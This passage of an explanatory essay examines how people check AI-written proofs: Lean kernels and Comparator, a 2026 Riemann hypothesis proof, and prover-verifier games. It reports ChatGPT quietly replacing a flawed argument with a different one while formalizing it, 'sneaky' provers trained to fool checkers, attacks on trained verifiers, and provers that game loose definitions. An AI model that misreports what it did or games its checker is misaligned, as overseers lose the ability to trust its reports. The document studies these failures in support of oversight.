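| Printing the axioms | A "sorry" or an unexpected axiom in anything the theorem depends on |
| lean4checker | Code that adds a theorem without sending it through the kernel |
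| Comparator | Deliberate attempts to change the statement, tamper with the check or exploit a bug in one checker |

Unreviewed AI-written proofs call for Comparator, but none of the four checks answers Buzzard's first question.

The answers to the other questions can change even if the code doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the pages of a website written by AI models. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. Eight theorems in other files now depended on an additional axiom because Lean had begun to use a different proof of a basic fact about numbers. The axiom was one of Lean's three standard ones, so the theorems were still sound, but most of the site's pages had said that their proofs didn't use it.

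### How Comparator fixes the statement in advance

Comparator checks a proof against a statement that someone other than the prover can write. Lean's *Comparator* documentation sets out the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file. It contains the statement and any new definitions, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. The prover submits a solution file that repeats the statement and adds a proof.
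3. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result.
4. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on, directly or indirectly.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and then runs it through the kernel, and through other checkers if the user wants.

Suppose the challenge is to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A dishonest prover could redefine "prime" to mean "odd" in the solution file and then prove an easy theorem. The line that states the theorem would look the same in both files, so a person who compared only those lines would miss the change. Comparator would reject the solution at step 4 because the definitions differ.

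Compiling a Lean file can run any program the file contains, including one that rewrites the challenge, so users shouldn't compile the solution themselves before they run Comparator. In proof-carrying code, the host sets its own safety policy, and the person who writes the challenge has the same role here.

Comparator is weaker when the challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge in which the prover must supply a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when P is. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the prover can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as P, which makes the proof trivial. The developers say that a person or another program must always read the definitions the prover supplies.

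Comparator also offers little protection if the prover writes the challenge. The file that Buzzard cites for Lech's conjecture is in a folder of Comparator challenges that OpenAI published with its own proofs. Comparator could confirm that the solution proves Corollary 5.4, but it has no access to the paper, so it can't detect that the paper's claims go further.

### Is it enough to check the statement?

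Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford, thinks people can oversee AI systems by reading statements and leaving proofs to software. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that someone who receives a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs to verify only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. Miranda admits that this is not trivial and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but says that checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof.

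The figures support this, even in hard cases. The definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups are long, but Axiom's proof has more than 7,000 times as many lines. People can also reuse definitions they have checked, so if somebody confirms those of the sporadic groups, readers of later theorems about these groups won't have to.

Miranda goes further and suggests that most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically. This claim is much harder to accept. The nine-line statement about the zeta function is short because mathematicians had agreed on the definition long before anyone wrote it in Lean. People have no comparable definition of a fair contract, let alone of love. A model that supplied one would be deciding much of the question itself.

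### Why no program can translate everything

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) are much more pessimistic about translating mathematics into Lean. They make one argument about statements and another about proofs, with different consequences.

The argument about formal statements is that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. The example given is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is easy, but the remark makes sense only if n exists.

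Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has a solution, because x can be n and y can be 0, so there is no smallest n without one. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the proof of a theorem about the number 1, even though the textbook's remark was about a number that doesn't exist.

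For other equations, n does exist. A perfect translator would have to tell the two kinds apart. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can do this in every case, even if it were given a solution to the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). The result builds on the proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions.

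This rules out a translator that always gives a correct answer. It doesn't rule out one that is sound but incomplete, which would refuse to translate the textbook's remark until someone proved that n exists. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a translator must sometimes refuse, and consider building a trustworthy one a major open problem. Their theorem barely weakens Miranda's argument, which depends on a person judging one particular statement, not on a program judging all of them. The example is more of a warning to that person, who has to know what Lean's function does with an empty set.

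### A Lean proof that takes a different route

They point out that even if the formal statement is correct, Lean's acceptance of a formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is right, because a model may have changed the argument while translating it.

They demonstrate this with a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. ChatGPT only had to produce a proof that compiled, so replacing the bad argument with a good one counted as success.

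Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Lemma 8.6 of the paper reverses a certain kind of differentiation on a function F and bounds the size of the result's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5.

The reason is a small change in method. Both proofs break F into waves whose frequencies lie on a two-dimensional grid. Each derivative of F with a known bound guarantees that the waves shrink by another factor of the frequency. Taking m derivatives of the result uses up m of those factors, and reversing the differentiation uses up one more. The paper has three left over, so the waves shrink like 1 over the cube of the frequency, fast enough for their sum to be finite. The Lean proof keeps four, which requires one more derivative of F.

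Another difference affects a bound on the fluid's pressure. The Lean version includes a quantity that the written one doesn't, and it avoids a theorem that the paper takes from another source. Neither difference means the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is.

A formal proof's validity doesn't depend on the accompanying prose. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hales likewise lists the Navier–Stokes result among formalized theorems. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down doesn't need the written proof.

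The difference between the written proof and the Lean proof matters to people who want to reuse the written one. A mathematician who takes Lemma 8.6 from the paper relies on a stronger bound than the one Lean checked. OpenAI's October papers build on one another. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other papers from the same release. If one paper borrows a lemma from another, a Lean proof of the source paper's main theorem may not cover that lemma.

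It also matters to people who want to understand why a theorem is true. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He wouldn't claim to know that one of OpenAI's theorems was true until he had studied it and convinced himself. A faithful written version of the formal proof would help with that. One that follows a different argument may still help, but readers have to check it like any other paper.

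### How often translations go wrong

The worst figures come from a project to translate whole textbooks. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 of them into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, it said it had formalized 56 per cent of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked through that book's statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Another user reported that the system had proved about 60 per cent of the results in a book on algebraic geometry, exactly those already in Mathlib.

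Meta had checked for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. Artificial Wasteland also used AI models as readers, with better results. The models compared the website's claims with its 26 Lean files and found thirteen statements that claimed more than the files proved, even though six kernels had accepted every file. The site's authors reread each of the thirteen before correcting it.

These figures and Buzzard's 13 per cent measure different things. The problem in OpenAI's release was mostly missing theorems, which are easier to notice than subtly wrong ones. None of the figures shows how often a current model would mistranslate a typical theorem. But Lean accepted the code in all three cases, so its acceptance is no evidence that a translation is faithful.

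AI models are probably more useful for finding mismatches than for ruling them out. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes proof, and it described both differences above and cited the relevant lines of code. A person can confirm a reported mismatch by reading the cited lines, but has nothing comparable to check if a model reports that everything matches.

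### Keep the claim short and approve it first

If a program checks the steps of a model's reasoning, the people overseeing the model can spend their time on the claim and its definitions. They should write or approve these before the model starts on the proof. The claim and definitions, including any definitions the model adds during the proof, have to be short enough for them to read in full.

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that a program never leaks passwords. If the model defines a leak as showing a password on the screen, its proof could be correct even if the program emails passwords to a stranger. The proof could be millions of lines long, but the person would find the problem by reading the one-sentence definition, unless it was buried among thousands of other sentences.

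## The Riemann hypothesis proof: 17 million lines checked before anyone understood them

The Riemann hypothesis suits formal checking well because its statement fits on one line, though the proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 is far longer. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files of Lean with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge published them with a four-page note and no paper. He had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

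That page count is much higher than the 60,000 that Landymore reported. If it is right, the proof has about 70 lines of Lean per page of prose, not 280. Landau's textbook took a similar 78 lines per page in Automath. So the argument was enormous even in prose, and translating it into Lean didn't make it unusually long. Alpöge admitted in his note that he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

### The line that people had to read

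For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals 0 at the negative even integers, called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays close to its expected value.

Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis. It requires the real part of a complex number s to be 1/2 whenever s meets three conditions: the zeta function is 0 at s, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1. The second condition excludes the trivial zeros, and the third is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

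The main risk in a definition like this is an extra condition that makes the statement easier to prove. For example, a definition that covered only zeros with real part above 7/8 would reduce the statement to the weaker theorem that OpenAI proved in October, and its proof could still pass every check.

The release also proves four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathlib had no statements of these theorems, so the release includes its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. They cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1, and "strictly" matters because some L-functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, two files contain the entire claim, and the other 175,185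 are there only to prove it.

The line about the zeta function is short because it relies on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, the zeta function and much else. An exported file with just the five statements and what they depend on has 51,692 entries. But the Lean and Mathlib communities point out that experts had vetted the definition before the proof existed, so nobody had to start checking it on 20 November.

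### One day of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran most of the checks within hours of the announcement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results as of that evening:

| Check | Result | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | All 175,187 files compile without errors | 16:43 |
| Axioms | The five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms | not given |
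| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepts every file | about 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepts | 19:05 |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepts | 21:19 |
| con-leche, comparing statements | All five theorems match the statements | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepts every file | about 21:55 |

The checker lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them only after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its data types, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche.

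The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. nanoda checked it in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. con-leche took under four minutes on 64 threads, or at most three and a half hours of processor time. The Kepler proof has only half a million lines, but its inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours because they required a huge amount of arithmetic. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to how much processor time checking takes.

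Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a Claude model helped check a proof that Claude had helped write. This would be a serious weakness if people had only Sutherland's word, but he published the exported proof, the logs and the commands, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same export. The export is a complete proof that can't run any code, so a sceptic can check it without using the original files. Some people were suspicious because the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, but the timing doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

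On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

### The runs that were still going

Maier notes that on the morning of 22 November, two versions of Lean's own kernel were still checking the exported proof. So was Comparator, which also checks that the theorem's statement hasn't changed. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. The communities' statement, issued a day earlier, already lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, so the two accounts may refer to different people's runs.

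By then, a related proof had passed a full Comparator run. It combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. The slow runs on the original proof soon mattered much less, because a far shorter proof of the same five theorems appeared on 25 November.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

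Volunteers started trying to shorten the proof almost at once. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes a project that removed everything the final theorems didn't use. This cut the code by only about 8 per cent, and the shortened version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

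The shorter proof came from Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude. They rewrote and reorganized the whole development instead of deleting parts of it, and released a readable edition and a compact one. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, and Jay give these lengths:

| Version | Lines, including comments and blank lines |
|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,507,967 |
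| Original after volunteers' trimming, 26 November | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 477,927 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 113,000 |

Without comments and blank lines, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Sernau put the original at about 15 million, so the rewrite is roughly 200 times shorter. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The compact edition takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled.

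Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked both proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that everything in the original compiled, that the theorems used only the standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. For the compact edition, he also ran Comparator in its strictest mode. After five hours, it confirmed that the five statements were unchanged and that all six kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran it with the sandbox and got the same result.

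Volunteers could trim little from the first certificate because its argument used nearly all of its 17 million lines. The rewrite succeeded because the theorem could be proved with a different argument. A certificate's length is only an upper limit on how long a proof has to be, and the first proof a model finds may be far longer than the shortest. Treating 17 million lines as a measure of the theorem's difficulty would have overstated it by a factor of at least 200.

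Further shortening has been slow. Dehaye, a mathematician who used to work on the zeta function, counted more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition by 27 November, which left it at about 480,000 lines. He thinks the effort is stuck and needs a new idea. He isn't a neutral judge, because he was working on his own shorter version when Anthropic's came out, but the line counts support his view.

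### Where checking becomes expensive

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was an earlier test of checking at this scale. It has 13 million lines, about 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) wrote on 9 September that the proof had appeared the week before and "hardly caused a stir". Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof for about thirty years, so few of them were waiting for a computer to check it.

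When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, he put it in a sandbox in case it tried to delete his files. The Xena post recounts that he told the company he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and that he got it to compile only on a large machine Anthropic lent him. A certificate is meant to let a checker verify a proof without trusting the prover, but a checker who has to borrow the prover's computer has to trust that computer. There is no reason to think Anthropic tampered with the one it lent Buzzard.

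An exported proof is easier to check because nobody has to compile the source code. But Sutherland estimates that Comparator needs about 100 gigabytes of memory to check the original Riemann proof and con-leche needs about 50, both more than most personal computers have.

The Riemann figures suggest that memory would be a problem for the billion-line libraries that, according to de Moura, some people are planning. If size, time and memory grew in proportion to the number of lines, the export would be about 3.5 terabytes. Checking it with con-leche would take a manageable three hours or so on 64 threads, but would require nearly three terabytes of memory.

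Frequent changes are a problem at much smaller sizes. According to Dehaye, people merged more than 6,000 changes to the Riemann proof in a week, at up to 460 an hour. At that peak, a change arrived about every eight seconds, while con-leche took more than three minutes to check the original, not counting the time to compile and export it. Checkers that recheck only what has changed would help. De Moura wants them too, but because rechecking with external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects.

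### How much people understood

Mathematicians had a rough outline of the proof within a day or so. Alpöge's note traces it to Stepanov's method, which settles a simpler version of the hypothesis using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over, and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of how to imitate it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps:

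1. A certain combination of sums over the primes up to x stays below roughly the square root of x. The bound holds throughout some arbitrarily late stretches of the number line, each running from a number Y to Y^(3/2).
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would conflict with this bound, so there are none.
3. Apart from the trivial zeros, the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so they must all lie on it.

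The guide links to Lean checks that cover only the last two steps and explicitly assume the bound from the first. Those two steps use well-understood methods, so the checks confirm that the difficulty lies in the bound.

People also had trouble explaining the bound. Rubinstein's guide, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from a version of the bound, but reduces that bound to thirteen further statements without fully proving any of them. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne discuss the proof. They already knew that the hypothesis was true, and most of them presumably came to learn why.

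### Does certainty without understanding count?

Knowing that the hypothesis is true is useful in itself, because thousands of published results assume it and mathematicians can now drop the assumption. The proof of Robin's inequality used Alpöge's theorem within two days, and whoever combined the two proofs didn't have to understand the larger one.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a formal proof nobody can follow isn't enough, because it provides certainty but no insight. They think mathematicians should be able to grasp and share a proof, so that each of them can check it without taking anyone's word for it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes a similar complaint from Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

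"Empty" is too strong, given how many results depend on the hypothesis. Anyone with a large enough computer can also check the proof, although they rely on software rather than on their own grasp of the argument. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing. The new theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians expect the same pattern in much broader families. To extend the proof, they need to know which steps depend on special features of the Dirichlet case. The Lean code contains that information, but it was practically impossible to find in the original version.

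Another proof released the same day had the opposite problem. It was written for people to read, but that didn't make it correct. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted the 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres records that about eight hours after the draft went online, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

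Months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao argued in a lecture quoted by McBurnett that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying proofs. Such work has become more necessary because, as Computational Complexity describes, some mathematicians now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow.

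### Fix the statement, then ask for a better argument

Someone overseeing an AI model can be in the position mathematicians were in on 21 November, sure of a conclusion but unable to use anything in the argument for it. Suppose a model proves that a railway's signalling software never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. If the proof passes a sound checker and the definitions are right, the railway can rely on it. But if engineers later add a siding, they won't know which parts of the proof depended on the old layout, or whether a small change to the software would be enough, so they will have to ask the model every time such a question comes up.

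The overseer can ask the model to rewrite an argument once a checker has accepted it. Sernau's team could replace almost all of Alpöge's code in five days without asking anyone to trust the new version, because the five statements stayed the same and software could check the result. A model could likewise try many shorter or clearer versions, and a checker could reject any that had lost a necessary step. A checker couldn't identify which valid version was easiest to understand, so people would still have to read them.

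## Training models to write solutions a smaller model can check

Lean can check a rewritten proof because every step is in a formal language, but language models mostly write ordinary prose, which no kernel can check. Another approach is to train a small model as the checker and a larger one to write solutions that the small one can judge.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a game about yes-or-no questions. The checker earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the checker answers yes, even when that is wrong. Their incentives therefore align when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the checker can rely on the prover's messages only if it can confirm them itself.

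In one experiment, each image contained a single plus sign, either red or blue. The checker had to decide whether it was blue but could see only part of the image, so the prover had to send it a position to examine. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of whatever looked most like a blue plus, and the checker examined that position and answered no.

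### Why the checker has to commit first

The outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game and found three ways for it to go wrong:

- If the checker knows the question before it chooses a strategy, it can simply choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and never learn to check anything.
- If the prover commits first, the checker can learn to interpret any informative message it sends. The prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing.
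- If both choose at once, they can settle on a good method of proof, but they can also get stuck with a checker that ignores every message and a prover that has no reason to send useful ones.

The game reliably leads to a good method only if the checker commits to a rule before the prover acts and before seeing the question. This order forces the checker to choose a rule that will withstand a prover that has access to the rule and searches for its weaknesses.

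To test the trained checker, they froze it and kept training the prover against it. They also used an optimizer to search directly for messages that would make the checker output "yes". Almost none of these attacks worked on the image task, but all of them worked against a checker trained with a prover that always helped.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models. The prover wrote solutions to grade-school word problems, showing its working, and the checker scored each solution for how convincing it was. Depending on its instructions, the same prover model acted as a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that scored highly, or a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect ones that did.

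They define the goal by two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the checker gives it the top score of 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem, if any prover from the same family of models writes an incorrect solution, the checker gives it 0.

These definitions differ from the usual ones because completeness requires the helpful prover to find the convincing argument itself, and soundness covers only provers in the family, even though provers outside it might be more capable. A solution counts as correct if its final number matches the answer key, even if its reasoning is bad.

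Training runs in rounds:

1. Collect solutions from the starting model, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. Train a new checker to score the correct ones above the incorrect ones.
3. Train a new prover, in both roles, to earn rewards from that checker.
4. Add the prover's solutions to the collection and return to step 2.

Each new checker is trained on the tricks that fooled the last one, so the sneaky prover has to find new tricks. Its early solutions rambled and contained obvious mistakes, such as 45 + 90 = 110. A later solution was to a problem in which two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 1,150/400 = 2.875 gallons, so they buy 3 and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover made only one error, writing 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to 4 and concluded that they pay $100 each.

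### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the checker commits first and neither side can do better by changing its strategy. This is because a sneaky prover could submit any incorrect solution that the checker scored well, and the checker would then lose by its rule.

The proof assumes a sneaky prover that can produce any solution, whereas a real model can produce only some and may never find one that fools the checker. It also assumes that some checker can score every solution perfectly, and it is unclear whether a small model can. Even if an equilibrium exists, training is not guaranteed to reach it.

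The theorem also assumes that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. The reward that worked best in practice broke this condition because it gave every solution with a below-average score the same penalty. A reward closer to the theory worked less well. It led the helpful and sneaky provers to develop different styles, which even a very small model could tell apart. The researchers suspect that the checker learned to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics.

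### Accuracy and human judges

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the prover had about a thousand times the checker's pretraining computation. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since overtaken. Checkers with up to about a sixtieth of the prover's computation gave similar results. When the checker had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into nonsense. A checker as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

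A comparison prover, trained only to get the right answer, became very accurate. But it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then gave solutions to 75 paid judges, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. Half the solutions were correct, and the judges made nearly 16,000 decisions. According to OpenAI, the judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimized solutions. With the helpful prover, the judges became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they were as accurate as with the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

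This is good evidence that solutions written for a small model can also be easier for people to judge quickly. Someone with an hour might do much better with the difficult solutions, but the experiment didn't test that. The evidence that later sneaky solutions were also harder for people to catch is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

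*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, against 80 per cent for the prover trained only for correctness. This loss of 20 percentage points, which came with clearer solutions, is called the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved half as much as the prover trained only for correctness, which suggests that the starting model solved about 40 per cent.

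### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues thought their figure might overstate the legibility tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model work in whatever way gave the best answers and training another to turn the result into a legible solution.

Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a solver only for correctness. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's working, in a game with a checker and a sneaky translator that argued for wrong answers. The solver stayed fixed during the game, so training for legibility couldn't reduce the solver's accuracy.

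| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older method | 22.3% |

The tax has almost vanished, but the accuracy figures don't show that the solutions became easier to check. The translator was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. That is enough to preserve the accuracy, however badly the translator explains the steps leading to the answer.

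Kim and Lee had no human judges, and one of their own examples is discouraging. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lends over two days, if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the translator's solution states that 42 books were borrowed on the first day, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the addition that an earlier version included. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The steps alone don't show which answer is right, so a checker has to use the question to work out that the last step is addition and then do it itself.

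The older method may also have been at a disadvantage because its prover had to work out the solution and explain it in one text, while the new system writes out its working before the explanation. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap. They also stopped the older method after four rounds, because its sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The older method lost about 35 points compared with the solver, far more than the 20 it lost in the original experiment.

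Finally, the models were small and old. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the checker was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. Since Qwen2 is the newer family, the checker may not have been weaker than the solver at school mathematics. The experiment shows that solving can be separated from translating while keeping the answers intact, but it does not yet show that this produces good certificates.

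### How checkable newer models are

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful the working of 12 open reasoning models was to much weaker ones. They gave a weak model opening sections of many different lengths from a stronger model's working, and recorded how often the weak model could finish the problem correctly. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last on this measure. Across all the models, accuracy and usefulness had a modest negative correlation of −0.39, though there were exceptions such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the most accurate and also the most useful.

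In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers. They removed the final answer from the model's working and asked another model to guess it from what remained, once with the question and once without. If the two guesses agree, the working probably contains what a reader needs. Agreement fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks. On some tasks, the model's answer seemed to be fixed before it wrote any working.

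Adding a reward for working that passes such tests fixed the problem without reducing accuracy. This suggests that the legibility tax isn't inevitable, although the test is lenient. Working can pass with steps missing, and GPT-4o mini, which did the guessing, was a strong model chosen for its ability to follow difficult reasoning, so a weaker checker might still have struggled.

### Trained checkers and fixed ones

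A trained checker can judge prose, but how far its acceptance can be trusted depends on the attacks it has faced. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack their checkers in three ways. Checkers with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood all three after the first round of training. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until the fifth round. Each attack lasted at most 8,000 training steps, so a longer or different one might have succeeded.

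*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a more ambitious trained checker, which judges whole proofs rather than final answers. A model learns to write proofs that this checker accepts, and the most difficult proofs are rechecked many times to produce new training data for the checker. The method assumes that a proof is more likely to be valid if many checks find no fault. That is reasonable, but as with the Kepler referees, it depends on how well the checks find faults.

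*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model against a fixed checker, a program that people have written and proved sound. The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for which there is a standard certificate. To show that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the model supplies 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of that equation, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

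No prover can make a wrong answer pass this check. For example, 9 also divides both numbers, but no whole-number multiples of 252 and 198 add up to 9, because any such sum is a multiple of 18.

Some fixed checkers use random questions and have a small chance, at most s, of accepting a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues require this limit to hold for every input and every prover. The model's guarantee is only an average over inputs. If the model convinces the checker on 90 per cent of inputs and s is 1 per cent, at least 89 per cent of its answers are correct. But a user with one particular answer doesn't need to rely on that average, because the checker rejects a wrong answer with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

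People can also make mistakes in a fixed checker, as the Lean kernel bugs showed. But they can compare its code with the rules it should follow and fix any differences. With a trained checker, they have only examples to compare it with. The disadvantage of a fixed checker is that somebody has to define the task exactly and prove that the checker is sound for it. Training on the school problems required only an answer key, although many important tasks don't have one either.

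### When to pay for a better check

An unreliable checker can still save work if people know when to overrule it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* considers two kinds of check. One takes little work and scores each answer from 0 to 1. The other is a strong check, such as an expert's review, whose verdict counts as final. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 70 per cent of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. The best policy then uses two thresholds, accepting answers above the higher one, rejecting those below the lower one and sending the rest to the strong check.

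The thresholds depend on the costs. Let a strong check cost 1, a wrong acceptance 20 and a wrong rejection 5. For an answer with score w, accepting costs 20(1 − w) on average and rejecting costs 5w. Accepting is cheaper than a strong check if w is above 0.95, and rejecting is cheaper if w is below 0.2. With 100 answers, the result might be:

| Score | Answers | Correct | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
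| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | Accept | 1 wrong acceptance: 20 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 15 | Strong check | 30 checks: 30 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | Reject | 1 wrong rejection: 5 |

The total is 55, compared with 100 for checking everything. Accepting every answer with a score of at least 0.5 and never using the strong check would give a total of 325, because it would let through 16 wrong answers.

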